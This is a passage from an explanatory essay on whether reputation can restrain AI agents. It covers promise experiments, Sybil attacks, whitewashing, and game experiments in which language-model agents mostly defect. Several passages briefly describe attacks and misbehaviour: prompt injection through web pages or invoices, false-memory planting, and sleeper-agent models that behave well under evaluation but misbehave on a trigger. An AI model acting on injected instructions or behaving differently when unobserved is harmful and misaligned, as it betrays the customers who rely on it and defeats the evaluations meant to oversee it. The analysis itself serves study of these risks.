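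It is harder to tell whether Anthropic lost anything that could have deterred it. The Maghribi merchants who avoided a dishonest agent were protecting their own goods. Many of Anthropic's customers, however, had no reason to punish the change, because they pay for capable models and a pause would have delayed those models. Employees, officials and members of the public who cared about the pledge did have a reason, but most of them bring the company no revenue. Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy by the end of May 2026, but it did not try to repair its reputation by restoring the old text.

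A harsher penalty would not necessarily have been better. If the public punished every reversal severely, a company that discovered its promise was doing harm would keep it anyway, and cautious companies would stop making promises. But promises would mean nothing if nobody punished reversals. One way to avoid both problems is to state in advance when a promise will lapse. Anthropic could have written in 2023 that it would pause only if its main competitors did so too. That would have reassured people less, but they would have known what they were relying on, and Anthropic could later have invoked the exception without breaking its word.

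### Promises with a delay

These cases all involve long periods of good conduct or good intentions, which might suggest that promises weaken with time. *Trust and Promises over Time* (Ederer and Schneider, 2022) tested this with 707 students in Zurich and at Yale, who played Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game for stakes about three times as high as in the original game.

The first player now gave up a safe $15 by staying in, and the second player gained $12 by taking the money instead of cooperating. In some sessions, the second player could send the first player a message beforehand. The researchers had some second players decide during the session, some within 24 hours of leaving, and some three weeks later. Both players knew the timing in advance. Each second player made ten choices, and a computer carried out one at random.

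Second players cooperated in 35 to 38 per cent of choices without messages and 54 to 57 per cent with them, depending on the delay. The delay made no significant difference in either case. First players also trusted more when they had received a message, and about equally whether the second player would decide at once or three weeks later.

As in the original experiment, messages made trusting profitable on average. Trusting was worth about $11 without messages and $16 to $17 with them, even after three weeks.

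Second players also usually remembered whether they had made a promise. The researchers asked them to reproduce their messages from memory, and after three weeks, 90 per cent of the remembered messages still matched the originals in whether they contained an explicit promise.

The comparison between delays is imprecise, however. Messages clearly still helped after three weeks, but the estimates don't rule out that they had lost half their original effect. It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the promises themselves. Second players who made an explicit promise cooperated in an average of 6.2 of their ten choices, compared with 4.2 for those who wrote something else, but trustworthy people may be more willing to promise. *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* reports another trust experiment in which people who promised were again more trustworthy, but average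 trustworthiness did not fall when people could send messages but not make promises.

Results from outside the laboratory are mixed. In *Promises on the go*, a field experiment at a German cafeteria, 63 per cent of students kept a promise to pay back at least half of €4, although breaking it had no foreseeable consequences for them, compared with 22 per cent who paid in a control group that had made no promise. Ederer and Schneider cite Meyer and Tripodi's finding that almost everyone who pledged to give blood at some later point failed to do so. Such a pledge has no fixed date, and no particular person is waiting for the donor to keep it.

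In Ederer and Schneider's experiment, people who had made an explicit promise still broke it in about four in ten choices. Cooperation was about as common after three weeks as on the first day, so the passage of time can explain few of these breaches. But Ederer and Schneider kept the gain from cheating at $12 throughout, so their experiment could not show what people do when the temptation grows while they wait, as it may have for the administrators of Evolution, or when keeping the promise comes to require a greater sacrifice, as Anthropic says it did.

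## Can a reputation attach to an AI agent?

Whoever was behind Jia Tan spent 28 months building a good reputation and lost it within days of the backdoor's discovery. An AI agent can gain and lose a reputation much faster. The person or organisation that runs the agent, its operator, can start a new one under a new name in seconds. The operator can also keep a trusted name and replace everything behind it, like an owner who sells a business overnight without telling the customers.

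Hu and colleagues argue that reputation cannot work for agents built on language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. They compare rating such an agent to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, whose distinct personalities may take turns acting and have gaps in memory. The score belongs to a name, but the one who next acts under that name may not be the one who earned it. Courts have argued for over a century about whether one personality should be held responsible for what another did. Those cases are about who deserves blame, but a reputation only has to help people predict conduct and give someone a reason to behave well.

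### Eight conditions and four features

Hu and colleagues list eight conditions that reputation needs. Six are things the café owner relied on when she trusted the roaster. The other two are sanction sensitivity (a bad reputation has to hurt the party who earned it) and social learning (others have to see the punishment and learn from it). They then describe four features of language-model agents that break these conditions.

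- Replaceable parts. An agent's configuration consists of its model weights (the numbers a model learned in training), instructions, tools and memory. The operator can change each of these separately, and one name may even cover several models that work together.
- Switchable persona. A model plays whatever character its instructions describe. In one study that Hu and colleagues cite, assigning a persona made a model's output up to six times as toxic. Characters can also drift without any new instructions, especially in long philosophical or therapy-style conversations.
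- Detachable memory. The weights stay fixed while the agent works, so it can carry a lesson forward only in stored notes, which the operator can erase. Outsiders can tamper with the notes too. One attack planted false memories with a 98.2 per cent success rate, using nothing but ordinary queries.
- Easy copying. An operator can run thousands of identical agents at once, or delete one with a bad record and start another just like it.

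| Condition | What it requires | Features that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The party who earned the record is still there | Replaceable parts, easy copying |
| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | Replaceable parts, switchable persona |
| Iteration | The same parties deal with each other again | Replaceable parts, switchable persona |
| Memory | The party and the community both remember | Detachable memory, easy copying |
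| Observability | Others can see conduct that tells them something | Replaceable parts, switchable persona |
| Sanction sensitivity | A bad reputation hurts | Detachable memory, easy copying |
| Costly identity | A new name is expensive | Replaceable parts, easy copying |
| Social learning | Others learn from the punishment | Detachable memory, easy copying |

Hu and colleagues trace all eight conditions back to the human body, which persists, suffers and is hard to copy. Economic theory requires less. The chain store in Kreps and Wilson's model feels no pain and only compares profits. An agent instructed to protect its operator's earnings could in principle do the same, and it would not need to remember its own past if it could look up its public record. Experiments are needed to show whether real agents behave this way. The conditions that concern identity and continuity are harder to relax,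 because without them the record describes a different agent.

### A thousand good ratings, then a new model

Suppose an agent that orders supplies for cafés has completed 1,000 jobs without a complaint. If the jobs were alike and its configuration never changed, this is strong evidence that it is reliable, because an agent that fails 3 jobs in 1,000 on average would have only a 5 per cent chance of such a record. Its operator then switches to a cheaper model and rewrites the instructions. The new configuration fails one job in five, but the agent keeps the same name and ratings.

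The agent's average success rate falls slowly after the change. After 53 more jobs, about 11 of them failures, it is still 99 per cent, and after 333, about 67 of them failures, it is still 95 per cent. Hu and colleagues note that companies that supply models over the internet routinely update them without notice, so an agent may change even though its operator has done nothing.

A café owner who knows about such switches can read the record more carefully. Suppose she thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the operator has switched since the last rating, and that the old configuration fails one job in 1,000. Her risk on the next job is about 1.1 per cent, and more than nine tenths of that comes from the possible switch. Another 10,000 good ratings for the old configuration would barely reduce her risk. As with the roaster's missing sack, one new failure should worry her far more than the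 average alone would justify, and she could leave at once.

Her caution doesn't help if the new configuration handles small orders well and then misuses the first large one. People can change like this too, but seldom overnight. A roaster who wanted to make 1,000 good deliveries before committing fraud would need 83 years at one delivery a month. An agent that takes ten minutes over a small job could do 1,000 in a week, and a hundred copies under one name could do them in less than two hours. Hu and colleagues call this "speed washing".

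A trusted agent can also become harmful without a change in its operator or model. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an invoice, and the agent may follow them. The agent's reputation then helps the attacker, because other people and agents accept what it sends them.

### Names that cost nothing

If customers do notice the failures and leave, the operator can drop the name and return under a new one, a practice called whitewashing. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how this affects everyone else.

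In their model, many players are paired at random each round. Two players who cooperate earn 1 each. A player who cheats a cooperator earns 2 while the victim loses 1, and two players who cheat each other earn nothing. After each round, a share x of the players leaves and newcomers take their places. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but players can take a new name at any time for free, and nobody can then tell them from real newcomers.

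If names were permanent, all players could cooperate, because they would cheat only someone who had misbehaved in the previous round. Free names ruin this arrangement, since a cheat can come back as a newcomer and receive full cooperation. It can be repaired if newcomers have to pay dues. When a newcomer meets an established player, the newcomer cooperates, but the established player cheats with probability p. Nobody gains by cheating and starting again if

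p(1 − x)(2 − x) ≥ 1.

A player who cheats an established player gains 1 now. With probability 1 − x, the cheater is still in the game next round and has to play as a newcomer, which lowers its payoff by p(2 − x) on average. Most of this loss comes from meeting established players who cheat newcomers, and the rest comes from losing the chance to cheat newcomers itself.

If a tenth of the players leave each round, established players have to cheat newcomers about 58 per cent of the time. When a share x of the players leave each round, the average player earns 1 − x/(2 − x) per round. That is about 0.95 instead of 1 if a tenth leave, and about 0.86 if a quarter leave. The burden falls on honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick mention a milder burden on newcomers among people who trade playing cards online, where the trader without a reputation has to send his card first.

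They prove that no equilibrium does noticeably better. The proof assumes a large population in which fewer than 30 per cent leave each round and players occasionally make mistakes. A few malicious players would have much the same effect as the mistakes. Without mistakes or malice, the threat that a single act of cheating would end all cooperation for good could keep everyone cooperating, but in a real market the first mistake would end it.

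When new names cost nothing, players who stay for ten rounds on average still keep about 95 per cent of the gains, so Hu and colleagues overstate the result when they write that cooperation "collapses". But the loss grows as identities become shorter-lived, and agents can be very short-lived. If an operator starts a new agent under a new name for every task, every agent is a newcomer with no record to consult.

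A fee for each new name could replace the dues, but differences in wealth make the fee hard to set. Suppose taking part is worth $10 to each player over an average stay of ten rounds, and cheating once gains the equivalent of $1. Suppose also that rich players care about a dollar only a hundredth as much as poor ones. The fee would have to exceed $111 to deter a rich player, and no poor player would pay that to join. A large company and a hobbyist running agents would differ in the same way.

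Friedman and Resnick prefer an identifier that each person can obtain only once in a given market. An intermediary checks who is asking, but never learns which identifier the person uses. They compare the method to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, so that the signature is copied onto a letter the signer hasn't read. For AI agents, the intermediary would have to issue these identifiers to operators, because it can count people but there is no natural limit to the number of agents a person can run.

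### Raters who don't exist

An operator who wants 1,000 good ratings in two hours can also invent the customers who give them. Creating false identities in this way is called a Sybil attack, and one probably helped Jia Tan. Douceur studied these attacks in *The Sybil Attack*, focusing on computer networks whose members know each other only through messages.

If no trusted authority certifies identities, two members can prove directly that they are different only by doing something that one of them could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a minute. Douceur shows that such tests have serious weaknesses:

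- A member with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest legitimate member can pass as 1,000 members.
- If the tests take place one after another, a single computer can take them in turn and pass as any number of members.
- If the network accepts anyone whom three existing members vouch for, an attacker who controls three identities can add as many more as he likes.
- If honest members do their checking at different times, even a weak attacker gains from vouching. With 300 honest members and three vouchers needed for each newcomer, he can acquire 100 identities.

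Douceur concludes that without a central authority, a Sybil attack is possible unless all members have nearly equal resources and test everyone at the same moment. He considers both conditions unrealistic in a large network.

*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) shows that a large class of scoring formulas can't make false identities useless once they get in. The paper treats the ratings as a fixed network of who rated whom. A formula is symmetric if it scores members only by their position in the network and gives no particular member special standing. It is trivial if everyone always gets the same score. No symmetric, nontrivial formula can resist attacks that use false identities, known as Sybil attacks.

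Symmetry is a weakness because an attacker can imitate the whole market with false accounts, placing one in the same position as the most trusted member. A formula that scores accounts only by position must give that account the same score as the member it imitates.

This result does not apply to formulas that start from a particular observer. A café owner could accept ratings only from people she trusts, and from people they trust in turn, with a limit on how much trust passes along each link. A thousand false accounts that praise each other would gain nothing if no chain of trust led from her to them. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which such formulas resist the attack. However, each agent no longer has a single public score, and an honest newcomer whom nobody in her circle has met looks no better to her than a false account.

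The two results do not rule out every defence against Sybil attacks, although Hu and colleagues call such defence "mathematically intractable" for agents. Douceur's argument assumes that no central authority verifies identities, but a marketplace can do this by checking passports or company registrations. Cheng and Friedman's proof does not cover personal scores. Both results apply equally to people with many email addresses, but agents make the attack easier because each false customer can now place orders and write reviews by itself.

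### What a fixed version can show

Easy copying and detachable memory make an agent hard to punish, but they also make it easier to study. If the configuration is fixed, a tester can put copies of the agent in the same situation 1,000 times, and none will remember the earlier trials, whereas a human roaster would notice the repetition. One copy's conduct is also evidence about the others, so 200 cafés that use the same version can pool their experience. The reputation would then belong to the version, much as it belongs to a make of espresso machine.

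Such tests can miss some faults. If an agent misbehaves only in a situation that arises once in 10,000 jobs, there is a 90 per cent chance that 1,000 trials will miss it. Testers may be unable to reproduce some situations at all. Hu and colleagues cite experiments with "sleeper agents", models that behaved well under evaluation but misbehaved when a particular trigger appeared, even after safety training meant to remove the behaviour. Copies of an agent also share its faults, so a forged invoice that fools one café's agent will probably fool all 200.

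The record must also belong to the version that the next customer gets. Hu and colleagues propose to ensure this through configuration binding, which uses cryptography to tie an agent's name to its model, instructions, tools and memory, so that any change triggers a new evaluation and resets the agent's reputation. If this worked, customers could again use the record to help judge the agent in front of them. The paper's conclusion that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to agents therefore seems too strong. It applies to agents whose configuration customers can't verify. These include agents under the identification schemes that Hu and colleagues examine, which verify a name, an account or a network address but not the configuration.

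Configuration binding raises what Hu and colleagues call the granularity problem. If every new memory counts as a change, an agent that learns on the job never builds up a record, but if only a new model counts, the operator can rewrite the instructions unnoticed. Frequent updates also keep records short. An agent that does 20 jobs a day and changes once a month completes 600 jobs per version. If all 600 go well, customers can be fairly confident that it fails less than 0.5 per cent of the time, but the same confidence in a rate below 0.3 per cent would take 1,000 jobs without a failure.

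Hu and colleagues rightly argue that even if better training is making models more stable, that stability belongs to a particular configuration, and an operator can still replace a stable model with another. Their argument about agents that keep learning after release is less convincing. They say such agents could learn from punishment, but their conduct would also keep shifting. People also learn and change, and in the theoretical models of lasting reputation, the possibility of change gives a party a reason to keep proving itself.

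### Operators and developers with something to lose

Customers can learn about a version of an agent from its record, but if they leave, the loss falls on the operator rather than the version. Like the roaster, though, the operator has little reason to behave well if he can easily return under a new name.

It therefore helps if customers rate the operator instead of the agent. Suppose he earns $1,000 a month from each of ten agents and has a monthly discount factor of 0.9, so each agent is worth $10,000 to him. If all ten run under one company name and a theft by any of them would drive away all his customers, he has $100,000 to lose. He can no longer save his reputation by deleting the agent that misbehaved. The drawback is that one faulty agent would also damage the reputation of the other nine.

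Companies keep a reputation although their staff and products change, but Hu and colleagues argue that this reputation rests on people, since shareholders lose money, executives may face prosecution and employees lose their jobs. They are right, but their argument also implies that a collection of replaceable parts can have a reputation that restrains it, as long as someone who controls the parts suffers when its reputation is damaged. Most agents today have an operator in that position. Hu and colleagues accept that an identifiable operator can bear the consequences, but object that this will become less common.

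They expect accountability to erode in two steps. First, chains of delegation grow longer. If a café's purchasing agent hires a freight agent, which hires a customs agent, and the beans disappear along the way, the person at the end of the chain becomes a "moral crumple zone", blamed for something he barely understood or controlled. Second, nobody is left to blame, because other agents created the agent or its owner has abandoned it.

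The first step is less damaging to reputation than they suggest. Builders answer to their clients for the work of subcontractors. The operator of the purchasing agent could answer to the café in the same way, which would give the operator a reason to choose the freight agent carefully. Blaming someone who could not have prevented a loss may be unfair, but it still deters him if he could have hired someone else. Blame no longer deters him when every available supplier is equally opaque, or when he cannot tell which link in the chain failed and so whom to avoid next time.

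Developers, the companies that train the models, could also carry part of the reputation. Hu and colleagues cite the 2025 AI Agent Index, which found that most of the agents it covered rely on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini. Customers who blamed every failure on the developer would therefore have few names to track. But a developer whose model runs in thousands of agents has little to lose from one bad agent, and can often reasonably blame the operator's instructions. The operator can blame the model, and a customer who sees only the failed order can't tell who is right. Ratings of developers are therefore better suited to faults that appear across many operators, and ratings of operators to other faults.

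Hu and colleagues also warn that a score for the agent itself may distract from both. People may entrust a well-rated agent with larger tasks, hold the agent responsible for any harm, and put less pressure on the companies that could have prevented it. This is a good reason to show the operator's name beside every rating, but not an argument against ratings.

### Agents without an owner

The second step in the erosion of accountability is harder to address, because when an agent has no operator, there is nobody its reputation can attach to. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then causes harm. Such agents may not be purely hypothetical, since Hu and colleagues report that some agents on blockchains (shared public ledgers for digital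 money) already control their own funds.

Leibo and colleagues borrow a solution from maritime law. A ship's owner may live abroad or hide behind shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself, and sell the ship or its cargo if nobody pays for the damage. The court can do this without believing that the ship is conscious. They suggest that a court could similarly seize an agent's operating funds or "arrest" its software. The agent would first need an address, by which they mean a stable point where others can identify it, communicate with it and hold it to its obligations. It might register with a trusted authority or have a cryptographic address.

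The comparison with a ship fits an agent's money better than its software. A ship is valuable partly because there is only one of it, while a copy of an arrested program can keep running elsewhere. Funds can't be in two places at once, and an agent needs them if it has to pay for its servers. An address with money attached is also an identity that is expensive to abandon, as Friedman and Resnick's model requires.

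Hu and colleagues grant that a large enough deposit could make false identities unprofitable. They object that this moves the burden from reputation to economic regulation and leaves the other three features of agents unchanged. The first objection is mostly about labels, because reputation depends on names that cost something to replace. The second is sound, because an operator who has paid a large deposit can still change the model behind the name unless someone also checks the configuration.

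A registry could also make records heritable, so that an agent built from another agent's model or memory would start with that agent's complaints as well as its good ratings. This would discourage an operator from deleting an agent with a bad record and launching a copy. It would do less against what Hu and colleagues call fork laundering, in which someone copies a trusted agent without permission, modifies it, and benefits from its resemblance to the original. Researchers have reproduced the behaviour of machine-learning models just by querying them, and a person who copied an agent this way would be unlikely to disclose its origin.

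Another proposal gives the legal identity to a company instead of a program. Hu and colleagues describe a scheme by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib for an "algorithmic corporation" that people own and AI systems run, and that can hold property, make contracts and appear in court. The company would keep its property, and with it a reason to behave, even if the models running it changed. Hu and colleagues welcome the idea, but say that it restructures liability and does not make the agent answerable to its reputation. That difference may not matter much to a customer who wants the beans or her money back.

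### How steadily agents keep an identity

Some developers think they can build the continuity that today's agents lack. In *Synergy*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe an agent whose identity consists of long-term memory, notes, a profile, skills, an agenda and lasting relationships with people and other agents. They expect this continuity to make the agent's conduct more predictable and to let others delegate work based on its track record instead of its own claims. Their experiments measure how much stored experience improves an agent's performance, but don't test either of these expectations.

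*Synergy* also shows how hard it is to separate continuity from copying. Nie and colleagues want an agent's accumulated experience to be an asset it can pass on, at least in part, to new agents. The new agents could then share the traits that distinguish the old one. Since an agent's memory and profile are stored data, anyone who controls the storage could also edit them.

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, measured how well agents keep to an identity they are given. They wrote 16 fictional identities, each with a name, a direct "parent" from which the agent supposedly descends, a mission, a set of values and a particular way of addressing its human collaborator. They installed each identity in agents built on three OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol, for a total of 48 agents. Each agent took 32 tests in separate conversations. In some it answered direct questions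 about itself, and in one it described itself and its origin in four sentences of its own.

| Detail | Agents that gave it when asked directly | Agents that included it in a free self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Its name | 48 of 48 | 14 of 48 |
| Its direct parent | 48 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Its form of address for the collaborator | 48 of 48 | 42 of 48 |

The agents still had the missing details. In a follow-up with eight identities, Zhao and Zhao asked specifically for three details, and seven of the eight agents included them all, compared with none when the request was general. A customer who wants to know an agent's ancestry should therefore ask about it specifically, though she would still have only the agent's word for the answer.

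Reputation depends more on conduct than on self-description, and the results for conduct were weaker. One group of tests asked agents to choose between lawful actions according to their declared values and working habits. Another tested whether false records, role-play and claims of authority could make them abandon their identity. Average grades ranged from 56 to 83 per cent for the first group and from 53 to 70 per cent for the second, depending on the model and the set of identities. These grades average partial marks, so a grade of 53 per cent doesn't mean that agents gave in to 47 per cent of the attempts.

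The marks also depend on the grader. GPT-6 Astra graded the answers, and when Claude Opus 5 regraded half of them, its average was 12.5 percentage points lower. The two gave the same mark less than half the time. Each agent took each test only once, and all the tested models came from one company, so the figures are weak evidence about agents in general. The counts in the table are more reliable because they record only whether certain words appeared.

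Zhao and Zhao installed the same identities in different models, but they did not test one agent before and after a change of model, which is the case that matters most for the 1,000 good ratings. They propose that test as a next step. It would have to compare what the agent does as well as what it says about itself, because a new model could read the old identity file, give the right name, parent and mission, and still order the wrong beans.

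## Do AI agents respond to reputation in experiments?

In principle, a reputation can restrain an AI agent that only compares payoffs. Researchers can test whether real agents respond this way by giving them a reason to cheat and checking whether agents whose later partners can see their record cheat less than agents whose partners can't.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *CoopEval* and also tested other arrangements that could support cooperation. They changed only the arrangement and kept the AI models and games the same, so differences in the results should reflect how well agents coped with each arrangement.

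### Four games and six agents

In each game, everyone does well if all players cooperate, but at least one player can gain by defecting (acting selfishly at others' expense).

- In the prisoners' dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate.
- In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to put one point into a pot. The pot grows by half, and all three share it equally, including anyone who put in nothing.
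- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player earns that number. If not, the player who named the lower number earns that number plus 2, and the other earns the lower number minus 2.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

| Game | Each earns if all cooperate | Each earns if all defect | Most a player can gain by defecting once | Loss in each later round if everyone then defects |
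|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners' dilemma | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Public goods game | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Trust game | 10 | 4 | 10 | 6 |

In the trust game, only the second player can gain by defecting against a cooperative partner. A first player who refuses to invest with a partner who shares earns 6 instead of 10.

The six agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash, which took part twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. Each agent's instructions were to earn as many points as possible for itself. The instructions omitted the games' names and labelled the choices neutrally so that an agent could not simply recall a famous strategy.

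In the reputation experiments, each agent met a new partner at random every round. Each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, so an agent could expect to play five rounds. In the simple version, agents saw what their partner had done in the last three rounds. In the fuller version, they also saw what the partner's earlier partners had done before meeting that partner, what those players' own partners had done before that, and so on within the same three rounds.

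These settings give a selfish agent enough reason to cooperate, provided that others punish defection. Suppose everyone who meets a cheat defects for as long as the breach stays on its record. The cheat then loses the amount in the last column of the table in each of the next three rounds, which is worth 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³, or about 1.95, times that amount. In the traveller's dilemma it gains 1 and loses about 5.9. The gain comes closest to the loss in the trust game, but it is still smaller, at 10 compared with about 11.7.

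### What a visible record achieved

Tewolde and colleagues converted all payoffs to a common scale, on which 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. A score of 0.4 in the prisoners' dilemma or the public goods game means players cooperated about 40 per cent of the time, with early rounds counting for more. In the trust game, it means first players invested about 40 per cent of the time. Whether second players shared the returns doesn't affect this score, because keeping them only moves points from one player to the other.

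The table below applies this scale to each game. Repetition means playing every round with the same partner. Mediation lets players hand their choice to a third party whose plan everyone knows, and contracts let them agree on payments that depend on what each player does.

| Arrangement | Prisoners' dilemma | Public goods game | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
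| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Reputation, simple history | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

When nothing supported cooperation, five of the six agents defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in every game except the public goods game, where it contributed about a fifth of the time.

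Showing agents each other's records raised cooperation in the prisoners' dilemma from 10 to about 40 per cent. But both forms of reputation did worse on average than any other arrangement. The trust game also contributed more to the simple version's average of 0.321 than the other three games combined. First players in that game were fairly willing to invest when they could see a partner's record, but the result doesn't measure how often the partner rewarded them.

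In the traveller's dilemma, agents with a visible record scored no better than agents without one, although a cheat there risked losing almost six times what it could gain. A weak incentive therefore can't explain why reputation did so badly. Tewolde and colleagues also prove that each arrangement can in principle support full cooperation among purely selfish players. But universal defection can also sustain itself, as the cafés' distrust could in the coffee trade.

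### Distrust from the first round

The agents seem to have started near the distrustful outcome and stayed there. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, models other than Gemini defected 50 to 100 per cent of the time in the first round, before any agent had a record. In later rounds, agents defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. Once most agents have a bad record, an agent that reads records correctly has few partners to cooperate with.

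Agents that began by cooperating gained little from it. In the public goods game with simple histories, the two Gemini agents earned about 1.01 points per round, barely above the 1 point they would have earned if everyone had defected. The other four agents earned between 1.05 and 1.22. With fuller histories, the Gemini agent that used reasoning earned only 0.95. Agents that were quicker to contribute should have earned more than the others if a good record had brought in enough help.

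The same models did better when they stayed with one partner. Two players who stay together can settle into cooperation whatever others do. When partners change every round, a few persistent defectors can affect everyone, and Tewolde and colleagues suggest that this may be why the models did worse in the reputation experiments. They also point out that changing partners requires every player to judge disputes between strangers correctly.

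More surprisingly, agents cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no history. If this held in an open market, an agent could get better treatment by abandoning a good reputation and returning under a new name. Friedman and Resnick's remedy for easily replaced names depends on participants cooperating less with newcomers than with partners who have a good record.

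But the experiment doesn't show how agents would treat a newcomer in an established market. The only partners without a history were those in the first round, when everybody was new. By the time an agent met someone who had just cooperated, it might also have met several defectors, so its lower trust may reflect what it had learned about the whole population. To separate the two explanations, researchers could introduce a new agent in the tenth round and compare how others treat it with how they treat an established cooperator.

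### How the agents explained their choices

Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to check the agents' written reasoning for 15 kinds of justification, such as maximising their own payoff or rewarding a partner for good behaviour. They left out the Gemini agent without reasoning because it gave no explanations.

With reputation in place, 58 per cent of explanations mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions, more than under any other arrangement. Agents also often considered whether they could trust a partner and how their choice might influence later behaviour, so they understood that a record could matter. But reciprocity, the intention to respond in kind to someone's past behaviour, appeared only when agents kept the same partner. Hardly any agent mentioned conforming to a social norm.

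These explanations suggest why the agents made so little use of the records. An agent that reads a partner's history only to predict the next move, rather than to reward good conduct, may defect to exploit a partner it thinks will probably cooperate. This evidence is indirect, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its choice, and because another model labelled that reasoning.

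### Why more history didn't help

Fuller histories should have helped agents tell a justified refusal from cheating. Tewolde and colleagues rely on this in their proof that reputation can support cooperation.

The fuller version also gave agents much more to read. In a two-player game, a simple record of three rounds contains three meetings. The fuller version contains seven, because it adds the earlier meetings of the players in it. In the three-player public goods game, it contains 13. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the extra information may have become clutter. A contract states how it changes the payoffs, whereas an agent given a history has to work out what the history predicts and how to respond. People may have a similar difficulty. In experiments cited in *CoopEval*, they often judged others by simple rules that ignore whom someone refused to cooperate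 with.

The evidence that more history does harm is weaker than the averages of 0.321 and 0.227 suggest. Their margins of error overlap. The fuller version did worse in all four games, but the gap was large only in the trust game, where first players invested in 43 per cent of cases with the fuller version and 67 per cent with the simple one. The researchers also varied the length of the record and the chance of another round in the prisoners' dilemma. Across five combinations, including the standard one, the simple version did better in three and the fuller version in two. It is safer to conclude that extra history didn't help these agents than that it generally hurts.

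With simple histories, agents cooperated less when another round was more likely. They cooperated about 54 per cent of the time when the chance of another round was 70 per cent, 41 per cent when it was 80, and 32 per cent when it was 90. This is another puzzle, because a longer future should make a reputation more valuable and so increase cooperation.

Part of the decline may come from how the researchers calculated scores. They weighted each round by how likely it was to take place, which is correct for measuring an agent's expected earnings. But the first round then counts for about 30 per cent of the score when the chance of another round is 70 per cent, and only about 10 per cent when it is 90 per cent. If agents began by cooperating and then lost trust in each other, the score would fall as the chance of another round rose, even if they behaved the same way. This would fit the finding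 that agents cooperated most with partners who had no history. It would still mean that the prospect of a longer future did little to restrain them.

### Would competition favour cooperative agents?

People who use AI agents may switch to the ones that earn the most, so an arrangement that works today might fail once the mix of agents changes. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this process for most of their arrangements. They began with equal numbers of each agent, then repeatedly increased the share of those that earned more than the rest.

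Without any support for cooperation, the average score fell from 0.072 to 0.021 as the more cooperative GPT-4o died out. Cooperation spread when it was supported, and the score rose to 0.992 with repetition, 0.999 with contracts and 1.000 with mediation.

There is no corresponding result for reputation. The simulation required data on how each model performed against every combination of opponents, and the researchers had tested each combination separately only for the other arrangements. In the reputation experiments, all the models played in one population and changed partners every round, so an agent's earnings depended on the whole mix of models. The paper's claim that competitive pressure makes these mechanisms more effective therefore doesn't extend to reputation.

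The payoffs in the public goods game are somewhat concerning, because users who switched to the highest-earning agents would have abandoned the Gemini agents, which were more willing to contribute at the start. But payoffs would have changed as those agents disappeared, because free-riders would have had fewer contributors to exploit. The figures don't show which agents users would have ended up with.

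The comparison between reputation and contracts also reflects a difference in whether agents could agree on rules beforehand. Under contracts and mediation, agents proposed rules, voted on them, and then played under a single rule that everyone knew. In the reputation experiments, they received histories but had no chance to agree on what counted as good behaviour. Tewolde names this lack of a shared norm as a possible reason for reputation's poor result. He also warns that the ranking applies to the versions his team tested and that other versions could rank differently.

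### When agents can gossip

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) report far more favourable results from another experiment. They built a system called ALIGN, in which agents send public messages about how others have treated them.

The main test was a donation game. Agents met in random pairs, and one of the two could accept a loss to give the other a larger benefit. No pair met twice, so the recipient could never return the favour. Donors and recipients swapped roles in the next round, with new partners. The instructions were for each agent to pursue its own long-term interest, and the agents understood that the game had no fixed end. In the baseline, only the two agents in a pair knew whether the donor had given or refused. With gossip, the recipient also sent everyone a message in its own words, in one of five tones that included praise, neutral comment and criticism.

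The researchers tested eight models, four ordinary chat models and four that they classed as reasoning models. Each population ran on a single model.

| Model | Type | Cooperation without gossip | Cooperation with gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking mode | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o Mini | Chat | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% |
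| Kimi-K2 | Reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | Reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | Reasoning | 0% | 69% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% |

On average, cooperation rose from about 6 to 86 per cent. The averages for Gemini, Kimi and Qwen are uncertain because results varied widely across each model's five runs. Some of their populations probably cooperated almost fully and others hardly at all, as one would expect if both trust and distrust can sustain themselves.

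Gossip also raised earnings in three other settings, including a simulated market where sellers chose the quality of their products. But in another game that ruled out direct repayment, one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, cooperated only 23 per cent of the time even with gossip.

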